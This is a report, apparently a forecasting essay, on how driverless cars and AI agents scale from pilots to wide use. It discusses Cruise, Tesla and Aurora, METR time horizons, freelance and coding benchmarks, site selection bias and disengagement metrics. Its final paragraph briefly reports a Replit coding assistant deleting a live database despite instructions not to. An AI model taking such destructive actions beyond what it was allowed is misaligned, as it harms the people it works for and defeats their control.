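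Cruise shows what the learning curve T(n) leaves out. Scaling means reaching new sites at the same standard and without human support growing in proportion. Cruise's short launch times were evidence of neither, and its operations staff still outnumbered its cars. The crash could have happened however many cities Cruise served, but a company that opens cities every few weeks has less time to find a fault and exposes more people to it in the meantime.

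### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. A month later, Elon Musk told investors that the service would probably reach half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. Late in 2025, InsideEVs reported that Tesla was operating in two markets, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and had safety monitors in its cars in both.

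Tesla gave its first rides without a human monitor in Austin in January 2026. By November, it was also running cars without one in Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but a supervisor still rode along in the Bay Area. Tesla had also introduced the Cybercab, a car built for driverless service, which made up half of its Texas fleet by the end of October.

Tesla reached eight cities in ten months, faster than Waymo did at that stage, but its cars had driven only about 3.3 million miles without supervision by October 2026. Waymo's cars drove more than that in a single week. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, even driving 3.3 million miles without injuring anyone would fall slightly short of showing that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Tesla's cars may be safe without a monitor, but that is largely unproved, and the number of cities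 they operate in doesn't prove it.

Technology held Tesla back in the first year. Texas law didn't require a person in each car, yet Tesla paid for one for seven months, which would have made no sense if the cars had been ready. The Bay Area is harder to interpret because California requires a series of permits before a company can carry passengers without a driver, and in 2025 Tesla held only the permit for testing with a driver present. The law kept supervisors in those cars, but a company confident of passing would have had good reason to apply for the other permits early.

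A company can have permission to operate in a city and still not carry riders there. Nevada's transport regulator has approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis in Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, for the coming year, compared with 1,000 for Waymo, according to 蕃新聞. By November, Waymo was carrying riders in Las Vegas but Tesla was not. A permit for 5,000 cars is weak evidence that a company will run that many, and a forecaster should give it much less weight than a few months of ordinary service.

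### Aurora's freight routes

For a truck company, a site is a route between two depots. Most of each route is motorway, so on a new route the software can reuse nearly everything it learned on the previous one. The company can also choose routes with the easiest roads.

Aurora had planned to launch driverless trucks in 2023, then in 2024. The first carried freight about 200 miles from Dallas to Houston at the end of April 2025. The trucks drove only by day and in good weather until July, when Aurora added nights. In October they began driving the 600 miles between Fort Worth and El Paso, and by February 2026 the network reached Phoenix, about 1,000 miles from Fort Worth. The time between new routes fell from about six months to about four, even though each route was longer than the last, but three routes are too few to establish a learning curve.

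Weeks after the launch, though, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Paccar, the truck maker, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora said the observer would not drive and the system didn't need one. That may well be true, but a truck with a paid observer saves no wages. Anyone who counted only miles "without a human driver" would have missed this cost.

Problems with the technology delayed the launch by two years. The observer was there because a supplier with its own reputation at stake did not fully trust the system. The law slowed Aurora in smaller ways. Federal rules require a trucker who breaks down to set out warning triangles, which is impossible with nobody in the cab. The regulator refused Aurora an exemption in December 2024 but granted a waiver in October 2025 that allowed flashing lights on the cab instead. California did not permit driverless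 heavy trucks in 2025, so Aurora could not extend its route west from Phoenix to the ports of Los Angeles.

### Shuttles that stayed on their routes

In the late 2010s, small electric shuttles appeared in dozens of city centres, business parks and campuses. Each followed a fixed loop at little more than cycling speed, usually with an attendant on board. This seemed the easiest way to start with autonomy, because engineers could map the one short route to the centimetre.

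A self-driving shuttle built by the French company Navya began service in Las Vegas in November 2017, and within two hours a lorry reversed slowly into it. The shuttle had detected the lorry and stopped, as its designers intended, but didn't back away as most people would have. May Mobility, an American company, started carrying office workers in Detroit in June 2018 and opened a route in Columbus, Ohio, later that year. In February 2020 another pilot in Columbus, with shuttles from EasyMile, had to stop after about two weeks, when a passenger fell from her seat during a sudden halt. Federal regulators then barred all EasyMile shuttles in the United States from carrying passengers until the company had improved their safety.

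Many of these pilots successfully carried passengers around a fixed loop but ended when their grants did. Shuttle makers had trouble surviving on such contracts. Local Motors, which made the Olli shuttle, closed in January 2022, and Navya became insolvent in early 2023.

Cost was the main reason. Suppose an attendant earns $30 an hour and the shuttle carries 10 people an hour. Labour then costs $3 a ride. A bus driver on the same wage who carries 30 people an hour costs $1 a ride, and the bus is faster. The shuttle could have beaten the bus on cost only without an attendant, but it stopped for anything unexpected and needed somebody to get it going again. Adding a second route didn't lower the cost per ride, because each route needed its own map, its own attendants and often its own grant. Total costs therefore rose in proportion to the number of routes.

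A forecaster in 2018 could have seen this without knowing anything about the software, by asking whether anyone had a date for removing the attendant and what would have to improve first. May Mobility eventually replaced its fixed loops with on-demand minivans.

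## Comparing test results with paid work and wider use

Launch dates for driverless services are public, but software agents spread inside companies, where outsiders seldom see them. Buyers therefore have to rely mostly on test scores, often from another line of work. A vendor might recommend its invoice agent because the underlying model writes excellent code. The buyer then needs to know how far success carries over from one field to another, and from tests to paid work.

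### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time, is the most quoted summary of what agents can do. To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes an average of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the curve is

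odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*s*

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *s* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even. On METR's original tasks *s* averaged roughly 0.87, so an agent with a two-hour horizon should complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks of about 24 minutes.

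The horizon describes task difficulty and has little to do with how long an agent can run. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

### From software to screens and roads

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other fields from published scores on nine benchmarks. In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Agents that operate websites and desktop programs had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, equivalent to a minute or two of a person's work, but were improving at similar rates. Reaching the horizons that the other fields had then would take these agents five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months.

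Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling around 0.6 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months in a field where the horizon doubles every four months. METR used a different method for Tesla, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the horizons.

These were rough estimates. OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, had only overall scores, so METR had to assume that success fell with task length as it did on software tasks. METR also expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can train on any task that is cheap to run and score.

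An example from Epoch AI shows how much measured horizons depend on the choice of field. If researchers had used chess to measure them, a similar analysis would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. That result would not have shown that those computers could do an hour of bookkeeping.

Computer use has since improved about as METR's extrapolation suggested. In 2025 the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, where people scored about 72%. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model scored 89.3% on the offline part of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. The two versions differ, so the scores don't form a single series, but the 2025 gap clearly did not reflect a permanent barrier. The rate of improvement in software predicted computer use better than the level of performance there did.

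### Horizons in late 2026

Time horizons on software tasks are now so long that they are hard to measure. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. A few weeks later it put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not support estimates above 16 hours.

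*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

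The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

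A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that extends the trend from the period when systems were moving through the easier range may be too high.

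### Why eight hours on a test is not a day's work

METR gives three reasons why an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't automate every job. The task lengths are based on how long newcomers to each task took, and an employee who knows the project would finish much sooner. The tasks come almost entirely from computing. They are also less messy than most work, with a clear goal that software can check and no need to consult anyone else.

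Epoch AI adds that ordinary tasks are hard to separate from one another. Writing an email takes a few minutes, but the writer may need to remember a conversation, know when the boss is free and have an opinion on a job offer. The invoice agent might need to know that a supplier's late delivery was settled over the phone, which it couldn't learn from the bills, however well it read them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. That puts the 50% horizon on these tasks at roughly two to three hours, compared with a working week on METR's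 tasks, a more than tenfold difference.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80% success. He estimated models' METR horizons from their general benchmark scores, and the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI had found internally and 41 times as long as those Google had found. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research.

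Some of the gap may come from whose time is measured. METR measures task length by how long a newcomer would need, while OpenAI may have estimated how long its own researchers would need. If so, a task OpenAI counts as three hours might take a newcomer a day or more. Counting it in newcomers' time would shrink the gap but wouldn't make the agents any more useful to OpenAI, since a company saves its own employees' hours.

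The agents have also improved quickly on this messier work. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed more than 23% of tasks twice as long, so the task length they could manage at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam points out that at an 80% success rate, progress between June and October was much slower than in the METR-based forecasts. These findings can both be true if agents sometimes succeed at harder work before they can do it reliably.

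The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users, a far larger difference than the one between the two task lengths. All the tasks were computing work at one company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers there were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, so an office with an ordinary budget might do worse.

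Agents do particularly badly where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers can automatically reward a model in training for code that runs, but can't quickly check whether a research idea was worth pursuing. Models' judgement is improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

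In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents the regular work of Epoch's staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked it by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with 65% of the available marks. This doesn't mean they completed 65% of the jobs. For example, an invoice entered with the right supplier and date but the wrong amount would earn two marks out of three, but a clerk would still have to redo it.

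### Projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole freelance job to a standard a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, developed it with the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the 240 finished projects they collected from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The agent receives the client's original brief and files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

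When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic lists 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The other leading models are well behind, with 51 projects for Opus 5.5 and 50 for GPT-6 Astra.

A client still has to find out which four in ten are good. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI agent as the judge, tuning it until its pass rate on older models matched that of human evaluators. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans passed 6.25%. One GPT-5.5 deliverable included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice. Automated checks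 that worked for last year's agent may therefore pass too much bad work from this year's, because the bad work looks more polished.

Time horizons don't predict agents' success on this index, because the success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. If anything, it rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A buyer outside software should therefore be wary of estimating an agent's chances from how long the job takes a person.

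The index also leaves out much paid work, because Scale and the Center for AI Safety excluded anything that requires talking to the client, physical work or months of waiting for results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed this index and two similar ones, and argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a profession. They still expect progress on such tests to go with real usefulness, which seems right. An agent that scores 41% is more likely to take work from a freelancer whose clients send a complete brief and never call than from one who spends half the week working out what the client wants.

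### Code that a maintainer would merge

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified accept any change that passes automatic tests. The people who maintain a program may reject a working change because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or will cause trouble later. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes by whether a project's maintainer would merge them.

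Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%. Users merged about 70% of Devin's changes in public projects that autumn, but they chose which tasks to give it, whereas a benchmark's tasks are chosen by its makers. The benchmark score may be more useful to a company about to give an agent all of its maintenance work. A company that will let its programmers decide what to delegate can hope for a rate closer to Devin's.

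Anthropic's table gives five recent models' scores on tests in several fields, so it also shows how well a score in one field predicts a score in another. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software changes) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 32.4 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 31.4 |
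| OSWorld 2.1, offline set (operating a computer) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 81.5 | 83.5 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 | – | 17.9 |
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robots) | 64.9 | 39.4 | 29.8 | – | 27.6 |

The models rank in a fairly similar order from test to test, but the gaps between them vary. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by less than four points on code but completes almost twice as many freelance projects. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks fourth on code but first on business workflows, the test closest to the invoice agent's job, so an office that chose its model by coding scores would not have picked it.

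### Twice the changes, a third more releases

Benchmarks leave out what happens to a finished piece of work inside a company. Two studies of programmers from 2026 followed it further.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against the worry that AI merely adds code that someone later has to remove.

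The doubled count of changes is weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. A developer told to double the count can split one change into two. The share of changes reverted also reflects only the errors that someone notices and chooses to fix by reverting. If that share stays at 2% while a team goes from 100 changes to 200, the team has four reversals to deal with instead of two, and twice as many changes to review.

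Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

A bottleneck would be enough to produce numbers like these. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and that deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole release takes 77% as long as before, so the team can make 30% more of them. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. (The 36% is chosen to fit, and the researchers' figures don't establish it.)

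The two studies are compatible because proposed changes are a form of coding activity, and releases come several steps later. A pilot that reports the agent's activity can resemble the first study while the business's results resemble the second. The invoice agent, for example, may triple the number of bills entered per hour without suppliers being paid any sooner if one manager still approves every payment on Fridays.

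### How agents reach regular use

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 cases in depth. Most of the agents in regular use were simpler than the demonstrations of the time. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. About 70% relied on instructions to an off-the-shelf model without training it further, and 74% depended mainly on people to judge the results. The builders named reliability as their biggest problem.

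These teams got agents into use by keeping tasks short and having people watch the work. That is a sensible way to start, but it doesn't scale if an agent needs a person every ten steps, because handling twice as many bills then takes twice as many people. Agents can do much longer tasks now than in 2025, but companies may or may not let them work longer between human checks.

The study can't provide a success rate because it concentrated on agents that people were using, and a rate must also count the pilots that never reached use. For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed more than 3,000 business and technology leaders. A quarter said their organisation had moved 40% or more of its AI pilots into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

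This answer is consistent with a wide range of average rates. The average would be 10% if the successful quarter had moved exactly 40% of their pilots into production and everyone else none, and nearly 55% if the successful quarter had moved all of theirs and everyone else just under 40%. Deloitte asked about AI in general, so agents may do better or worse. It ran the survey in August and September 2025, so even a 2026 report describes older systems. The leaders' expectations don't help estimate the rate, because people running pilots generally expect them to succeed.

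"In production" is also a low bar. An agent that one department uses every day is in production, and may never reach a second.

### Where the 95% figure came from

The most widely quoted figure is much gloomier: 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, according to newspaper reports in the summer of 2025. The source was *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

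They reported how many organisations had got how far with two kinds of tool. The last column divides successful use by pilots.

| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it into successful use | Successes as a share of pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Tools built for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the 5% in the lower row. It includes the 80% that had never run a pilot, so it is not the failure rate of pilots. Among organisations that had run one, one in four succeeded with a specialised tool and four in five with a general chatbot.

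The standard for success was also strict. A specialised tool counted as a success only if users or executives reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that clerks liked and used every day could easily count as a failure if nobody had measured its effect. The researchers described their percentages as only directionally accurate because they came from interviews rather than company accounts.

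The percentages in the lower row must be based on small numbers. If they describe the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten had piloted a specialised tool and about three of those had succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. A forecaster can reasonably take a starting rate of about one in four for specialised tools from this report, with a wide margin, but not one in twenty.

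### The first sites are not a fair sample

Even an accurate count of successful pilots wouldn't show how well an agent will do at the next site, because the first sites differ from later ones. Economists call the resulting error *site selection bias*. Hunt Allcott measured it in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), using an energy-saving programme run by the American company Opower.

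Opower mailed households reports that compared their energy use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. Electricity and gas companies tested the reports in 111 experiments involving 8.6 million households. In each experiment, the households that got the reports were chosen at random, so the measurement of the effect at each site was sound. Allcott used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101. The predictions were substantially too high.

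He traced this to how sites joined. Power companies in areas where people cared more about the environment were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more to the reports. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy, which had the most to cut, before moving on to others.

This case is worrying because the usual remedies were already in place. There were ten sites, each with a proper experiment. Allcott also adjusted for observed differences between households, as a forecaster does when reweighting a pilot's failure rates by the new mix of cases. The adjustment fell short because the places differed in ways the household data did not capture.

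Agent pilots can lead to the same error for similar reasons. The first office has usually volunteered, and it has a keen manager, tidy records and someone on staff who enjoys getting software to work. The vendor has good reason to choose that office over one that uses three accounting programs and keeps some records on paper. The most successful pilots then become the published case studies.

Suppose a company has 40 offices. In ten of them the records are tidy, and the invoice agent handles 95% of bills unaided. In the other 30 it handles 75%. If four tidy offices volunteer for the pilot, the company will see 95%, but across all 40 offices the agent would manage 80%. Clerks would have to handle 20% of bills instead of 5%, four times as many as planned. Running the pilot for another year would only measure the 95% more precisely. If the company had picked the four offices at random, the chance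 of getting only tidy ones would have been about one in 400.

The published evidence on agents has the same weakness at a larger scale. OpenAI's researchers build the agents they use, and the firm that He and colleagues studied had already committed to doubling its output. Results from either may be accurate but still poorly predict how agents will perform in an accounts department that wasn't consulted about using them.

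Unlike Opower's program, an agent can improve a great deal between its first site and its fiftieth, as the Remote Labor Index scores did within about a year. Better software may outweigh the disadvantages of the later sites, so results can hold steady while each new site is more difficult than the last, which makes the bias harder to see. Running the current version again at an early site would separate the effect of better software from the effect of harder sites. If it now does much better there than at the newest site, the later sites are harder.

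## Judging indicators by what they predicted

A buyer who can't trust the average from a few early sites needs a better indicator to measure during a pilot. An indicator is useful if, before the outcome was known, it differed between the pilots that later scaled and those that did not. Many of the numbers companies publish don't meet this standard, because they were also good for projects that failed.

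### Numbers that nearly everyone had

Scoring a demonstration properly requires counting every attempt and working out what share finished without help. Outsiders seldom get that count, so they judge by how good the run looked. A good-looking run rules out very few problems, although a poor one is a real warning. Google's early rides looked good, and so did Tesla's 2016 video and the drives Cruise gave journalists in the autumn of 2017. The Information reported in 2018 that, before those drives, Cruise had trimmed at least one bush in San Francisco so that the cars would not mistake it for something moving and swerve. The cars also took detours around junctions that Cruise had blacklisted, such as those with faint traffic lights.

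Total miles are easy to add up and are needed for the rule of three, but how companies rank can depend on which miles are counted. In the year to November 2023, Waymo's test cars drove 4.86 million miles in California and Cruise's drove 2.65 million, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). Cruise drove more miles with nobody at the wheel, 2.06 million to Waymo's 1.19 million. It lost its permits a month before the reporting period ended.

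The share of runs that succeed is a reasonable first filter. Devin scored 13.86% on SWE-bench and later completed 3 of 20 tasks (15%) in Answer.AI's own test. The benchmark score was a much better guide to that result than Devin's launch video, though with so few tasks the close match could be luck.

We can score announcements by the share of past deadlines that companies met. In January 2021, Brooks checked 21 dated predictions about driverless cars that he had collected in March 2017. Twelve of the dates had passed, and none of the predictions had come true. Elon Musk had said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. Sceptics can get dates wrong too. In 2018, Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up point would arrive no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened a very similar service, if we allow for its remote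 helpers, to everyone in San Francisco in 2024.

A lack of money is a bad sign for a company, but plenty of it is a poor predictor of success. General Motors paid $581 million for Cruise in 2016 and spent billions more before giving up. Uber gave away its self-driving division in December 2020, along with $400 million in cash.

### California's count of takeovers

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their *disengagements*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines a disengagement as the self-driving mode switching off because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Analysts used the reports to calculate miles driven per disengagement. If a company is going to scale, this figure should rise over time and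 recover quickly after the company moves to new streets.

Waymo and Cruise led this ranking for years. The 2018 figures below come from Waymo (2019) for Waymo and *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) for Cruise. The 2019 and 2020 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and the 2021 figures come from Choi's *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*. Cruise's 2022 figure comes from Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Autonomous Vehicles Will Soon Be Safer Than Humans, and Some Already Are*, and the last row comes from The Robot Report.

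| Year to November | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | About 8,000 | About 41,700 |
| 2022 | – | About 96,000 |
| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements in 583,624 miles |

Anyone who used this measure to choose between the two companies in September 2023 would have chosen Cruise. A crash on 2 October ended Cruise's service.

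Companies had a lot of freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. Harris explains in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo's test drivers took over many thousands of times a year. Waymo then simulated what would have happened without each takeover and reported only those where the car would have done something unsafe, which left 124 for 2016. Bosch reported more than 1,400 in 983 miles. Official descriptions of the rule are also inconsistent. The California DMV's 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, which would have required Waymo to report thousands.

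The figure also depends on where a company tests. Waymo's fell by almost three quarters in 2021, when it moved much of its testing into San Francisco. Waymo was changing to a new vehicle at the same time and blamed the vehicle for the drop, according to Brad Templeton's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* on 4brad. Either way, the figure got worse because Waymo had taken on something harder, and within months it was driving in the city with nobody at the wheel.

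Miles driven under a deployment permit, which a company needs for a full commercial service, did not count towards the disengagement record. As Waymo's service grew, its ordinary driving dropped out of the record, leaving the difficult testing. In 2025 Waymo averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement, according to Consumer Watchdog. That was fewer than in 2020, although the service had expanded from one city to five.

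A falling disengagement count can be a bad sign. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that as a car improves, its test driver probably trusts it more and pays less attention, and so may miss some of the moments when a takeover is needed. Companies can also push the count down. Chris Urmson, by then running Aurora, told Claims Journal (2020) that judging companies by the rate creates an "odd incentive", because test drivers feel pressure not to intervene. Cruise's Kyle Vogt complained that the metric led companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. In January 2020 he called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, but a year later Cruise's blog advertised three months without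 one.

Mild and severe failures count equally in the disengagement total. In the October 2023 crash, the Cruise car's worst mistake was to pull over with a person underneath it. A test driver would probably have kept the car stopped, and the company would have reported one disengagement, the same as for a takeover beside a badly parked van.

Disengagement rates are also imprecise when they rest on few events. AutoX, a Chinese company, had the best rate in 2021, with one disengagement in 50,100 miles. That single event is compatible with a true average anywhere from 9,000 to almost two million miles per disengagement. Cruise recorded no disengagements in 2023, but by the rule of three, its cars could still have needed a takeover every 195,000 miles on average.

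### What the count was still good for

Differences of a factor of a hundred or more in miles per disengagement did have some predictive value. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (February 2019) judged that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox behind them. Waymo and Cruise went on to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. In 2020 Apple drove 145 miles per disengagement, BMW 41, Mercedes 26 and Toyota 2.4, and none of them had a driverless taxi service in California by mid-2026.

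The disengagement count also partly revealed the problems with Tesla's 2016 demonstration. Tesla reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles that year, or about one every three miles, and nearly all of them happened in four cars over one long weekend in October. In early 2017, Harris suggested that Tesla might have been filming a promotional video. Ashok Elluswamy testified about the repeated takes five years later.

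A low number of miles per disengagement did not always predict failure. Aurora averaged only 330 in 2020 but later ran driverless trucks in Texas. It had moved most of its testing into simulation, so its 12,208 miles on California's roads were a poor sample of its work.

Zhao and colleagues tested this indicator formally. They fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and found that the models could forecast the trend well. They recommend such forecasts for planning road tests, but not for deciding whether a car is safe. A new software release can raise the failure rate, and the forecast won't change until the next failure. The test also shows only that past disengagements predict future ones, not whether they predict which company will scale.

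California dropped the reports in April 2026 because, in the DMV's words, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to fetch it or drive it away, including how many minutes it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency crew. They must also report hard braking during tests, system failures that made a test driver take over, crashes and total miles. Most of these requirements apply to paid services as well as to tests. Whether a car was stuck is much harder to dispute than whether a takeover was necessary, but the rules are too new for anyone to know what the figures predict.

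### Six better candidates

| Indicator | How to compute it | What it should show if the pilot will scale |
|---|---|---|
| Results on held-out places or tasks | Failure rate on new cases divided by failure rate on familiar ones | Close to 1, with both rates low |
| Time and cost per added site | Months and staff hours until the system works unsupervised, for each site | Falls from site to site |
| Human support per unit of work | Hours of help of every kind per 1,000 rides or bills | Falls as the volume grows |
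| Failures of a new type | New types of failure per 1,000 cases, with repeats counted separately | Both fall |
| Severity of the worst failures | The most harmful events, each with its cost or a grade of harm | Nothing the operator couldn't repair and pay for |
| Liability and published data | Whether the operator pays for the system's errors, and whether it publishes failures together with the miles or tasks | Yes to both, before anyone forces it |

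The evidence for held-out results as an indicator comes mostly from experiments like those with driving models and disguised code. Driving companies don't publish their failure rates for the first week in a new city, so outsiders can't check whether the ratio would have predicted which pilots scaled.

Time per added site is a better indicator than its record suggests. In September 2023 it wrongly favoured Cruise, which had launched quickly in Phoenix and Austin, over Waymo, which had still not opened its San Francisco service to everyone. The indicator works only if every site has to reach the same standard before it counts as open, and Cruise's small night-time services did not reach that standard.

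For human support, the trend can be reduced to one number:

support exponent = ln(growth in support hours) / ln(growth in work)

If the invoice agent's workload rises from 1,000 bills a month to 4,000 and the clerks' hours rise from 50 to 100, the exponent is ln 2 / ln 4, or 0.5. An exponent of 1 means help grows in proportion to the work, as it did with the shuttles and their attendants. An exponent clearly below 1 means help grows more slowly than the work, which is the kind of scaling that matters to a buyer.

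Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer checks the output before it takes effect. That checking is human support, so an assistant can reach millions of users with an exponent near 1. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that the same model could run a process nobody checks.

It's safer to count new and repeated failures separately, per 1,000 cases, than to track the share of failures that are new, which can rise as a system improves. Suppose the invoice agent fails 20 times in its first month, ten of them in new ways, and twice in its sixth month, both in new ways. The share has risen from 50% to 100% even though the agent has become much better, because the vendor fixed every failure it found. Repeated failures are more worrying than new ones because they mean a fix didn't work. Waymo's failures with closed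 freeway lanes and school buses both recurred after a software update, whereas the one in which a police officer disappeared from a car's view seems to have been new.

Severity needs a list, because even a careful score can hide it. Rabanser and colleagues give each broken rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high harm, and compute

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of the violations)

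An agent that files 4% of bills in the wrong folder, at a weight of 0.25, gets the same score of 0.99 as one that pays 1% of bills to a fraudster, at a weight of 1. The researchers do keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. In their customer-service test, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They also mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

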